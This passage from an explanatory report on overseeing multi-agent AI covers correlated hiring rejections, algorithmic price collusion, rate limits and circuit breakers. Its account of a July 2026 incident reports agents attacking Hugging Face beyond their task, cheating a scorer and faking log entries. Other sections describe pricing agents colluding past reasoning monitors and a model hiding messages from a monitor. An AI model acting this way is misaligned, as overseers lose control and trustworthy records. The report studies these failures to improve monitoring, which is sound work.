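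Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the studio and shared its findings with the other AI companies. It also shares technical signs of model-copying campaigns with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Sharing can help them find the rest of an operation after one of them has noticed part of it, but not if every part looks ordinary to the provider that sees it. Pooled monitoring like that simulated for banks by Project Aurora could address that problem, but it would also expose far more of people's conversations.

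## Harm that arises between agents

In the dating-app network, one studio controlled every persona, so investigators who linked the accounts could find somebody responsible. Agents can also cause harm together when they work for different owners and nobody has planned it. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide the failures of such groups into three kinds:

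- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal fail to work together.
- Conflict: agents with different goals fail to cooperate, even though all of them would gain from it.
- Collusion: agents cooperate when people don't want them to, for example by keeping prices high in a market that depends on competition.

They also list seven risk factors that can contribute to these failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics (such as the feedback between trading programs in the 2010 flash crash), problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and weaknesses in multi-agent security. Emergent agency means that a group has goals or abilities that none of its members has alone.

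For someone building a monitor, the most useful distinction is how the agents' actions come to be connected:

| Connection | Example | What the monitor has to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity: the agents make the same mistakes without interacting | Ten employers' agents reject the same applicants | One person's results from many agents |
| Mutual adaptation: each agent responds to what the others do | Two pricing agents learn not to undercut each other | Prices and costs across a market over time |
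| Open coordination: the agents exchange messages | Agents divide up work on a message board | The messages, and the trajectories of the agents that wrote and read them |

### The same applicants rejected everywhere

Outcome homogenisation means that the same people get the same result from many decision-makers. Suppose ten employers each use an AI agent to screen applicants, and each agent wrongly rejects half of the qualified ones. If the agents' errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a qualified applicant is (½)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If all ten agents use the same model and it judges each applicant the same way every time, the chance is 50%. If the agents use five models with independent errors, each shared by two employers, the chance is (½)⁵, or about 3%.

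In all three cases, an audit of any one employer would find a 50% error rate, and the average applicant gets five wrongful rejections. With independent errors, almost everyone still gets at least one interview, whereas with a single model, half of the applicants get ten interviews and the other half get none. An auditor can detect this difference only by following applicants across employers.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) did this with about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants by how they play online games. Its algorithms are simple classifiers rather than language models.

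For each applicant, the researchers multiplied the rejection rates of the positions that person had applied for, which gives the chance of being rejected from all of them if the decisions were independent. The actual rate was significantly higher, however many positions people had applied for. Among those who applied for four, 10% were rejected from all four. Independent decisions would have produced only about 3% at pymetrics' average rejection rate of 41.8%. That result is based on more than 35,000 people. The study's headline figure, that 4% of people who applied for ten positions were rejected from all ten, is based on only 522 people, about 21 of whom were rejected every time.

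Bommasani and colleagues made the same comparison with an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants rejected everywhere closely matched what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues take the contrast as evidence that relying on a single vendor makes rejections more alike.

The contrast is suggestive, but the experimenters designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and a weak one might be rejected by ten unrelated employers. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality, so they cannot tell how much of the excess is due to the shared vendor. Some of it probably arose because pymetrics reused each person's game results for 330 days, so a single bad session could count against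 someone in several applications.

The same data show that combining too many decisions can hide harm. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which meets the 80% standard. When the researchers examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions fell significantly short of that standard for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. An auditor therefore has to link applications across employers to find people who were rejected everywhere they applied, and also examine each position separately to find unfair treatment of a group.

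### Correlated errors in language models

Employers that choose different language models may still make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Picking at random among the wrong answers would give 33%, but even unrelated models would probably agree more often than that because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. If that pattern has continued, today's models may make more similar mistakes than the ones in the study.

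The researchers also used 20 language models to rank real résumés for simulated employers, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers, each using a model picked at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 75% if all the employers had used the same model and 0.3% if they had ranked applicants independently at random. Some of the applicants who got no interviews may have been poor candidates, since all the employers were filling the same job.

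Kim and colleagues cite an argument by Peng and Garg that homogenisation through a shared model can benefit applicants on average, because employers still hire about the same number of people and applicants with several offers can choose the job they like best. But applicants who get no offers do not share in this gain.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

Pricing agents can harm customers even if they use different models and never exchange messages. Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs each of them $6 a unit. Every day, 100 customers buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal, and none will pay more than $10.

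If both shops charge $10, each sells 50 items and earns $200 a day. A shop that cuts its price to $9.90 sells all 100 and earns $390. But if the other shop responds by charging $6 from then on, the first shop's later profits fall to zero. Let δ be the value today of a dollar of profit earned tomorrow. Keeping the price at $10 is better for the shop if

200 + 200δ + 200δ² + … = 200 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 390,

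which holds when δ is at least 0.49. With ten shops, each would earn only $40 a day at the high price, so δ would have to be at least 0.90. High prices are therefore harder to sustain when there are more sellers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that laboratory experiments with people confirm this.

When sellers keep prices high without communicating, economists call it tacit collusion. A reviewer who checks one decision at a time sees a shop leave its price at $10 or match a competitor's price cut, both of which are ordinary business decisions.

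In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that simple algorithms competing repeatedly in a simulated market can learn by trial and error to keep prices above the competitive level, even when they cannot communicate. They used Q-learning, in which an algorithm estimates the long-run profit from each possible price in each situation and updates the estimates with experience. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, its rival cut prices too, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

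Later studies found that the result depends on how much the algorithms explore, how similar they are and how the market works. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested seven standard learning algorithms in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. In 25 of the 28 possible pairings, prices ended close to cost, though some pairs took millions of rounds. In one clear exception, an algorithm played against a copy of itself and prices stayed 93% of the way from cost to the highest price allowed.

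### Language models as pricing agents

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises work by Fish and colleagues, who were the first to test whether language-model agents would reach high prices without being told to collude. They found that the agents could do so in a market where the sellers' products differed slightly.

Bichler and colleagues found that the outcome also depends on how a company sets up its agent. Some of their agents chose a new price every round after reading the full list of recent prices, including the competitor's. Two such agents kept prices high even in the market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. Other agents read only a summary of past results and, every 25 rounds, gave a set of prices with a probability for each. When two of these agents competed, prices moved towards cost.

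Pairing different kinds of agents sometimes produced a more complicated pattern. One agent kept its price high, and the other learned to charge slightly less and take the customers. From time to time, the first agent briefly cut its price to make some sales, then raised it again. The prices never settled, but both sellers could keep them above cost. An auditor who expected two steady, matching prices might miss this pattern.

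Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to examine the whole set-up, because the same model can compete in one set-up and sustain high prices in another.

Differences between sellers may also restore competition. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) presents a model in which collusion is harder to sustain when the agents differ in patience, and tests it with agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1. In the two-shop example, if one shop has a δ of 0.9 and the other a δ of 0.4, the impatient shop does better by cutting its price, however patient the other is.

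A monitor that reads agents' reasoning may still miss collusion. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine language models in markets with two or three sellers and measured how faithfully the models' written reasoning reflected their intentions and the way they set prices. The most collusive model accurately reported that it meant to cooperate, so a monitor might catch it. But the model whose reasoning best matched its pricing also kept prices above the competitive level, and its reasoning could be accurate without containing anything that looked like a plan to collude.

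### Screening prices and margins

Competition authorities can look at the market instead. A screen is a statistical test that uses prices, margins or market shares to pick out markets that deserve investigation. It might flag markets where margins rise after sellers adopt new software, or where prices barely move when costs change.

Margins are more informative than prices alone. If the shops' price rises from $7 to $8 because their cost has risen from $6 to $7, the margin is still $1. If the cost has stayed at $6, the margin has doubled.

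The best-known evidence comes from German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing software from 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2020 estimate that adoption raised margins over the wholesale price by 28% in local markets with two sellers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites research showing that margins in these markets rose after both sellers adopted the software, but not when only one did.

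The main objection to screens is that high margins can have innocent causes. Demand may have grown, rents or wages may have risen, or a competitor outside the data may have closed. The petrol study's comparison rules out some innocent explanations. If the software had only helped stations find the times when drivers would pay more, a single adopter should have benefited too. But stations chose whether to adopt the software, so places where both stations adopted it may have differed in other ways, such as already having growing demand.

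Software can also raise prices without learning to retaliate. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites work by Brown and MacKay showing that prices rise for all sellers when only some of them have faster pricing technology. A slower seller gains little from a price cut if its competitor can match the cut within minutes. Customers pay more whether or not the software has learned to retaliate, but the distinction may matter in court. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" for their own results because of its legal meaning.

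A screen is therefore better suited to starting an investigation than to proving a case. Unlike human managers, AI agents can be copied, so investigators could run the copies in a simulated market, force one to cut its price and see how the other responds, as Calvano and colleagues did. Investigators would need each agent's instructions, memory and market data, since the set-up affects the result.

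*Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which simulated companies run by language models sold several products and could not communicate directly. The companies divided the market, each specialising in different products. A screen for this behaviour would have to track which products each company sells as well as its prices.

### The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks found a way to communicate and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

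Many of the tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way, and agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some noticed that they could leave messages for each other on an internal system they all used to download software. About 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mostly hoping to learn how their tasks would be scored.

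Individual transcripts contained plenty of evidence of wrongdoing. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and most continued anyway. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. METR used an AI model to search all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it had and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did so.

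A monitor reading one agent's reasoning would therefore often have had grounds to raise an alarm, so the incident is not a pure case of aggregate harm. Understanding how the agents organised themselves still required the joint record, because one agent's transcript might show only a request from another agent. METR traced messages back to the agents that wrote them and found that one coordinator had sent hundreds of assignments, which other agents often divided up and passed on. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that originated with that coordinator.

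Reading the agents' transcripts together also helps explain behaviour that would look self-defeating in a single transcript. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help others. In one five-minute period, seven agents stopped running, more than in any other five minutes of the surrounding 16 hours. Another agent then warned the group to abandon a risky experiment because its volunteers had fallen silent. METR did not confirm that the experiment had ended those runs, and the possible link could be noticed only by comparing many transcripts.

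METR's investigators first worked from a partial record of about 285 transcripts, which covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity related to the attack. They read messages, identified the agents' conventions and learned a good deal about their reasoning, but were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. OpenAI then provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had. With these, the investigators could trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them and reconstruct the large joint projects.

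An outage on July 4, before the attack, was a warning sign that came from the agents' combined activity. Their heavy use of the shared system caused it, and OpenAI started a security investigation in response. OpenAI then replaced the system with a fresh copy, which erased the messages on it, and restarted its experiments on July 7. By the next day, agents were communicating again. A count of their total activity on the system might have revealed the problem early, though it wouldn't have shown what they were planning.

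The agents' similarity probably made coordination easier. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single research model, and METR observed that they often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense on their own. METR suggests that the agents implicitly shared context because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. They were also willing to help one another at their own expense, which a calculation like the two shops' would not predict. Hammond and colleagues' definition of collusion covers such cases because it includes agents that share an aim their developers do not want them to pursue.

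The agents used many abbreviations but did not disguise their messages to each other. Other agents might disguise theirs. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4, a much older model, passed a secret message to another model undetected 26% of the time while an equally capable model read the exchange.

Some agents also faked entries in the record of their own actions. METR found faked entries in at least 96 of its transcripts, about 7%. All the fakes it found were small tests by agents looking for a way to fool the automated scorer, but METR could not rule out subtler cases. Faked entries violate one of Schneider's conditions, that an agent must not be able to alter the monitor's memory. Investigators could also check the transcripts against a second record, the message board.

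The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse them. The model made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but was not confident that the investigators would have noticed. A monitor that is the same model as the agent may also overlook errors that it would have made itself. In Kim and colleagues' tests, models acting as judges accepted wrong answers that matched their own mistakes.

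## Rate limits and caps on quantity

A rate limit caps how many actions one identity may take in a given time. It is meant to limit how much can happen before a person notices a problem. Unlike a monitor, it does not distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones.

### The token bucket

Engineers often build rate limits with a method called the token bucket. A token here is a permit for one action, unrelated to the tokens of text that a language model reads. The bucket holds at most b tokens and gains r tokens an hour until it is full. Each time the agent proposes an action, the software follows three steps:

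1. Add r tokens for every hour since the last request, without going above b.
2. If the bucket holds at least one token, remove one and allow the action.
3. Otherwise, refuse the action or make it wait.

In any period of t hours, the agent can use at most the b tokens that a full bucket holds at the start and the rt tokens that arrive later. So

number of actions ≤ b + rt.

If no action can do more than h of harm, and the harms simply add up, then

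total harm ≤ (b + rt) × h.

Suppose the company gives its purchasing agent a bucket with b = 10 and r = 2. The agent can place ten orders at once, for instance to furnish a meeting room, and then two an hour. It can make at most 10 + 2 × 24 = 58 purchases in a day, which cost $55,100 at $950 each. The most it can spend in a day without a manager's approval is $58,000, because only orders above $1,000 need approval.

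This bound applies to any 24-hour period, so the agent cannot use one day's allowance just before midnight and another just after, as it could under a daily cap that resets at midnight.

### Slow accumulation

How much protection the limit gives depends on how often somebody looks at the purchases:

| Time between checks | Most purchases the agent can make | Cost at $950 each |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 12 | $11,400 |
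| One day | 58 | $55,100 |
| One week | 346 | $328,700 |
| 30 days | 1,450 | $1,377,500 |

If nobody checks the agent's purchases, the rate limit only determines how fast the company loses money. An agent that places two orders an hour around the clock spends $45,600 a day, and none of its orders are refused. It could exceed the $100,000 annual budget with its 106th purchase, after 48 hours.

To enforce the budget with a rate limit alone, the company would have to keep the agent to 105 purchases a year by adding only one token to the same ten-token bucket about every 92 hours. The agent could then place no more than 11 orders in any week, even a week in which the company opened a new office. A running total enforces the budget without limiting weekly orders. The rate limit is still worth having as well, because with only a running total, a faulty agent could spend the whole year's budget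 in an afternoon.

A cap can also depend on review instead of time. The company could allow at most ten purchases that a manager has not yet checked, with each check making room for more. If the manager goes away for a week, the agent stops at ten purchases instead of continuing to 346, but harmless work stops too.

All of these bounds are useful only if h is reasonably small. If an agent can delete a customer database, a limit of two actions an hour offers little protection. The bounds also fail when harm comes from a combination of actions. An agent that reads customer records and then publishes them uses only two tokens, so it can stay within the limit.

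### Limits and alerts for AI agents

Companies that sell access to AI models already limit how fast customers can use them. Anthropic's 2025 developer documentation described a token bucket with separate limits on requests per minute and on the amount of text the model reads and writes, as well as a monthly spending limit. These limits applied to a customer's whole organisation, so starting more agents did not increase the customer's allowance.

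Rate limits and spending caps on model calls mainly protect computing capacity and control bills. An agent may need only a few hundred words of text to order $950 of chairs, and the spending cap covers the cost of running the model, not the cost of the chairs. A company that wants to limit its agent's purchases has to set that limit on the payment tool.

Software for running agents often has built-in caps. In 2025, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents stopped a run after ten turns unless the developer set a different limit. A turn is one call to the model plus any tool calls that result, so ten turns could include more than ten purchases.

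Some controls that look like limits only send alerts. In 2025, Google Cloud, which businesses can use to access Google's Gemini models, let customers set a budget, but according to its documentation, the budget did not cap spending. It sent alerts as costs approached the chosen amount, and customers who wanted usage to stop had to program that themselves.

An alert does not limit harm by itself, because the harm continues until somebody reacts. Suppose the purchasing agent triggers an alert on Friday evening and the manager reads it 60 hours later. The token bucket limits the agent to 130 more purchases in that time, costing up to $123,500 in total.

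A limit may also stop an agent without anyone finding out. Many programs respond to a refusal by waiting and trying again, so an agent that keeps hitting its limit may just work more slowly for weeks. An operator can easily fix this by setting up an alert for when an allowance stays used up for longer than usual.

### arXiv's cap on submissions

Two recent caps on the number of research papers show how quantity limits work when AI makes an activity much easier. Both apply to people, many of whom use AI tools, rather than to autonomous agents.

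arXiv is a free online archive where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced that from October 1, 2026, each person could submit at most two papers per calendar month. Submissions had roughly doubled in two years, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the September papers had generated almost 9,000 support tickets. arXiv called the cap a stopgap while it improved its moderation tools.

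Submissions to arXiv rose despite its author cap, reaching a record 42,152 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

The record is weak evidence that the cap failed. October has one more day than September, and submissions per day rose by only about 1%. Submissions had grown by an average of 2.8% a month over the previous two years, and that growth alone would have brought the October total to about 41,500. arXiv had also set records in October in earlier years, so the record may be partly seasonal.

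A conference deadline may also have contributed. Papers for the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading theoretical computer science conference, were due on November 2. An early version of STOC's call for papers required authors to submit each paper to arXiv first, though the organisers later said they would post the papers themselves. STOC eventually listed 1,665 papers, and arXiv's total rose by 1,789 between September and October. Many STOC authors would have posted to arXiv anyway, so the deadline could explain anything from very little of the rise to most of it.

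Nobody knows how many papers arXiv would have received in October without the cap. A cap on each person does not cap the total, because the rule does not limit how many people may submit. At two papers each, 42,152 submissions require at least 21,076 submitters.

The total is also a poor measure of what arXiv wanted to achieve. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. If 500 people had each been submitting 12 papers a month, the cap would remove 5,000 of those 6,000 papers. Moderators might then be much better off even if 7,000 other people each submitted one good paper and the total rose. A fairer test would compare the number of papers from the heaviest submitters, and the hours moderators spent on them,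 before and after October 1.

### STOC's limit of five papers

STOC limited each author to five submissions for its 2027 conference. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. The organisers thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600 in 2027, or perhaps many more without measures to slow the growth. The public list has 1,665 papers, which is slightly above that range and about twice the number in each of the previous two years.

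Submissions to other conferences also rose, by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, which are in the same field, and they tripled to 60,000 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. STOC's submissions grew more than SODA's and ITCS's but less than ICLR's, which suggests no clear effect in either direction. The comparison is rough because ICLR serves a different field and the deadlines fell at different times in a year when AI tools were improving quickly.

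Even a clear drop would have been hard to attribute to the cap, because STOC also stopped accepting anonymous papers, made every submission public and required authors to record a video explaining their work. Each of these changes could discourage people from submitting papers they did not understand. The cap could have had little effect if few authors had planned to submit more than five papers.

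### Extra identities

Separate buckets have the same weakness as separate budgets, since n identities get n times the allowance:

number of actions ≤ n × (b + rt).

With a bucket each, the purchasing agent and its four sub-agents can together make 290 purchases in a day, at a cost of $275,500.

arXiv's rule has a gap of this kind because it counts only the person who submits a paper. In a blog post the day after the announcement, telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would get round the limit by having different co-authors submit. Avasthi (2026) points out that arXiv itself advises co-authors to coordinate who submits, and that paper mills, businesses that mass-produce papers for sale, can rotate submitters in the same way. Ten co-authors can post 20 papers a month with all ten names on every one.

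STOC counts every listed author instead, so the same ten people could submit only five papers with all their names on them. They could still submit 50 by putting one name on each, but then only one of them would get credit for each paper. This deters researchers, who want credit for their work, but it would not deter somebody running a group of agents, who has no reason to care which agent's name is on a payment.

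Making identities harder to obtain also helps. Gault reports that in January 2026 arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, when previously an academic email address had been enough. For agents, an operator can start every new identity with an empty bucket, so that creating one does not allow an immediate burst of ten purchases. The five agents could then make 240 purchases on their first day instead of 290. The improvement is small because most of the allowance comes from the refill.

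As with budgets, a single bucket for each owner or task is the more effective remedy. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents on the main message board each sent an average of about 58 messages and files in under a week. A limit of 20 a day per agent would not have restricted the average agent, while a limit on the whole group could have slowed the exchange considerably.

When agents share a token bucket, one faulty agent can use up the tokens and leave the others unable to work. Operators can reduce this problem by also giving each agent its own smaller bucket and requiring a token from both for each action. A cap on combined exposure applies a shared limit to the total amount many agents put at risk, rather than to the pace of their actions.

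### Heavy users with good reasons

Avasthi mainly objects that the cap hurts the wrong people. A laboratory may finish three papers at once after two years of work, and a student may want to post several thesis chapters together. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, so an author can lose half of a month's allowance to a moderator's mistake.

arXiv's defence is that moderators' time is scarce and that rejected papers use it too. Dietterich adds that the flood of poor papers can delay good ones by days or weeks, so honest authors pay a price without a cap as well. Avasthi would rather see better automated checks, with faster treatment for papers that link their claims to data and code. That could spare honest researchers, but moderators would have to trust the checks, and arXiv needs some way to cope until it has them.

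Part of the harm comes from using a calendar cap, which does not carry unused submissions forward. The laboratory that submitted nothing for two years still has to spread three papers over two months. A token bucket that gained two tokens a month and held six would let the laboratory submit all three at once, but it would also allow up to 30 papers in a year instead of 24, and up to eight in a single month.

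Another answer is to allow exceptions, as STOC did by letting authors send the committee's chair a request with a justification. An operator of agents could also raise the limit for users with a long record of harmless activity, though an attacker can build up such a record on purpose. Handling requests for exceptions also takes people's time, which arXiv was trying to save.

### Actions of different severity

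Under a cap on the number of purchases, a $20 box of pens counts the same as a $950 order of chairs. The purchasing agent would have to stop after buying 58 boxes of pens in a day, even though it had spent only $1,160.

In a weighted limit, each action uses tokens in proportion to the harm it could do. Suppose one token represents one dollar, the bucket holds 9,500 tokens, and 1,900 more arrive each hour. The agent can still spend at most $55,100 in a day, whether on 2,755 boxes of pens or 58 orders of chairs. That maximum no longer depends on the $1,000 rule, because larger purchases use more tokens. A purchase above $9,500 cannot go through without somebody's help.

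Price is a convenient weight, but many actions have no price. An operator might count an email to a colleague as one token, an email to a customer as five, and a mass mailing as one per recipient. These numbers are guesses. If an email to a customer can do ten times as much harm as its weight implies, the true bound on that kind of harm is ten times what the operator thinks.

A graduated limit makes the response depend on how much of the allowance is left. The software might alert a manager when half is left, ask for approval when little is left, and refuse further actions when none is left. This gives a legitimate user a chance to explain a busy day before work stops. Approvals also need a limit, because a manager who approves every request without checking it would remove the bound altogether.

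## Circuit breakers that halt activity

A rate limit applies all the time, whether or not anything is going wrong. A circuit breaker does nothing until a measured outcome crosses a set threshold, and then it halts everyone it covers. Suppose the company now has 40 purchasing agents, which normally spend about $4,000 an hour between them. Its circuit breaker needs five parts:

- Measured outcome: the total that all 40 agents have spent in the past hour.
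- Threshold: $20,000.
- Scope: every purchase by every agent.
- Duration: at least one hour.
- Restart rule: a manager must find out why spending rose before purchases resume.

If an error in the stock list makes every agent order $950 of chairs twice an hour, the agents together spend $76,000 an hour and reach the threshold in about 16 minutes. Rate limits alone would not stop them, because two orders an hour is within each agent's allowance.

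Software engineers also use "circuit breaker" for a program that temporarily stops calling a service that keeps failing. In model training, the term refers to a technique that interrupts a model's internal activity when the model starts to produce something harmful.

US stock exchanges have had circuit breakers since 1988, so most of the evidence about them comes from financial markets.

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

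On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. At the lowest point, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down about 9%. The market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report. *The Flash Crash*, a paper by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length.

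According to the regulators, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. Eastern time to protect the shares it held against a fall in the market. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. The trader used an algorithm, but could have sold the contracts as one block or managed the sale personally, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Every minute, the algorithm was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

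That rule works badly when volume rises without new buyers. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the algorithm sells 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 40,000, it sells 3,600.

High-frequency traders, whose programs can trade within fractions of a second, at first bought some of the contracts, building up a net holding of about 3,300. They then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m., according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, but Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders and other short-term intermediaries together never held a net position of more than 6,000 during the four days studied.

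By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the E-mini market, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. In Senate testimony for CME Group, which runs the market, Duffy (2010) described a final drop of 12.75 points in about half a second, as several participants sold 1,100 contracts.

An automatic safeguard then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard responds to chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The market reopened slightly higher and rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes, according to CME Group.

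The pause covered only the E-mini. Many individual shares kept falling, and between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Some shares sold for one penny. The market-wide circuit breaker did not halt trading because the Dow never fell 10%, the first threshold. Even a 10% fall would not have halted trading, because the crash began at 2:32 p.m. and the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) shows that this threshold did not apply after 2:30 p.m.

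### No single faulty order

A reviewer checking orders one at a time would have had little reason to block any of them. The mutual fund company was reducing its risk, and its algorithm spread the sale over many small orders. High-frequency traders were reducing their own holdings. The stop orders came from customers trying to limit their losses. The buyers who withdrew made matters worse without placing any new orders to review.

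The regulators' account is still disputed. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes during the crash as they had on the previous three days, while slower intermediaries responded differently. This makes it harder to blame the crash on a sudden change in the fast traders' behaviour, though ordinary behaviour can still make a crash worse. The regulators drew partly on an early version of this study, so the study and the official account are not independent.

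Kirilenko and colleagues summarise other explanations for the crash. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the large seller never placed orders that would trade immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen examined the seller's trades and found that half of its orders were of that kind. They suggested that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index may have broken down. Easley and colleagues found unusual trading patterns hours before the crash.

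In 2015, US authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with spoofing, or placing large E-mini orders that he intended to cancel, and alleged that he had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing the following year. The case did not establish how much of the fall he caused.

Prices began to recover as soon as trading resumed, which suggests that the pause helped, but nobody can know what would have happened without it.

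### Current US rules

The SEC approved new market-wide rules in 2012 and made them permanent in March 2022, in an order on the New York Stock Exchange's proposed rule change (2022). They measure the fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) gives these thresholds:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Length of halt | When the rule applies |
|---|---|---|
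| 7% | At least 15 minutes | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m., once a day |
| 13% | At least 15 minutes | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m., once a day |
| 20% | Rest of the trading day | Any time in the trading day |

After one of the shorter halts, each exchange restarts trading in its own listed shares with an auction that matches buy and sell orders at a single price. If the first halt came at the 7% threshold, trading halts again only if the index's fall reaches 13%.

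Separate price bands cover individual shares. For most of the day, trades in most large companies must stay within 5% of the share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. These bands can stop a collapse in one share even when the index barely moves. Neither rule caps the losses of a single firm, such as Knight Capital, which lost more than $400 million through faulty trading software in 2012.

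The exchanges have had trouble choosing the market-wide thresholds. The first ones, set after a 22.6% crash in 1987, were fixed numbers of points on the Dow. In early 1997, the exchanges raised the lowest threshold to 350 points, about 5.4% of the index when they proposed it. The index then rose, so when it fell 350 points that October, the drop was only 4.54%. The Dow had fallen by that much on 11 earlier days since 1945, and SEC staff saw little sign that the market was running out of buyers. The exchanges switched to percentages the next year. A company that fixes a spending threshold in dollars will have the same problem as it adds agents.

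### The magnet effect

A trader who expects a halt may sell before it starts, to avoid being stuck with falling shares. If many traders do this, they push the price towards the threshold and trigger the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, compared a model market with a circuit breaker to the same market without one. With the breaker, trading surged and prices moved more sharply as the price neared the threshold, which made a halt more likely. Their analysis of real market data supported these predictions. In the model, halts prevent people from sharing risk, but they are not always harmful because they can also reduce damage from irrational speculation.

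In January 2016, for example, a new rule in China halted trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved 5%, and closed the market for the day if it moved 7%. The index fell through both thresholds on January 4, the first day of trading under the rule, and again on January 7, when trading ended within half an hour of the opening. Regulators suspended the rule the next day.

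*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* examined those two days and found that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of shares that rose to their daily price ceilings during the market collapse. On one measure, the pull of those ceilings became six times as strong when the index came within 3% of the circuit breaker's threshold, which suggests that some buyers also hurried to trade before a halt.

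The two halts don't show how far prices would have fallen without the rule. The Shanghai market fell by more than 5% again on January 11, after the suspension, so the halts were not the only cause of the turmoil. But the thresholds were badly chosen. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would stop trading until the next day, so sellers had a strong reason to hurry. The US thresholds of October 1997 were also close together. When trading resumed after the first halt, prices soon fell to the second threshold and the market closed early. The MWCB Working Group reports that people in the industry believe this design may have added to the selling.

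### The four US halts of March 2020

In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the S&P 500 fell by 7% on four days, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group compared those days with January 2020 and with other volatile days that spring. Second-to-second changes in quoted prices were unusually large on the four days, but soon after trading resumed they fell to about the level of the other volatile days. Every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm.

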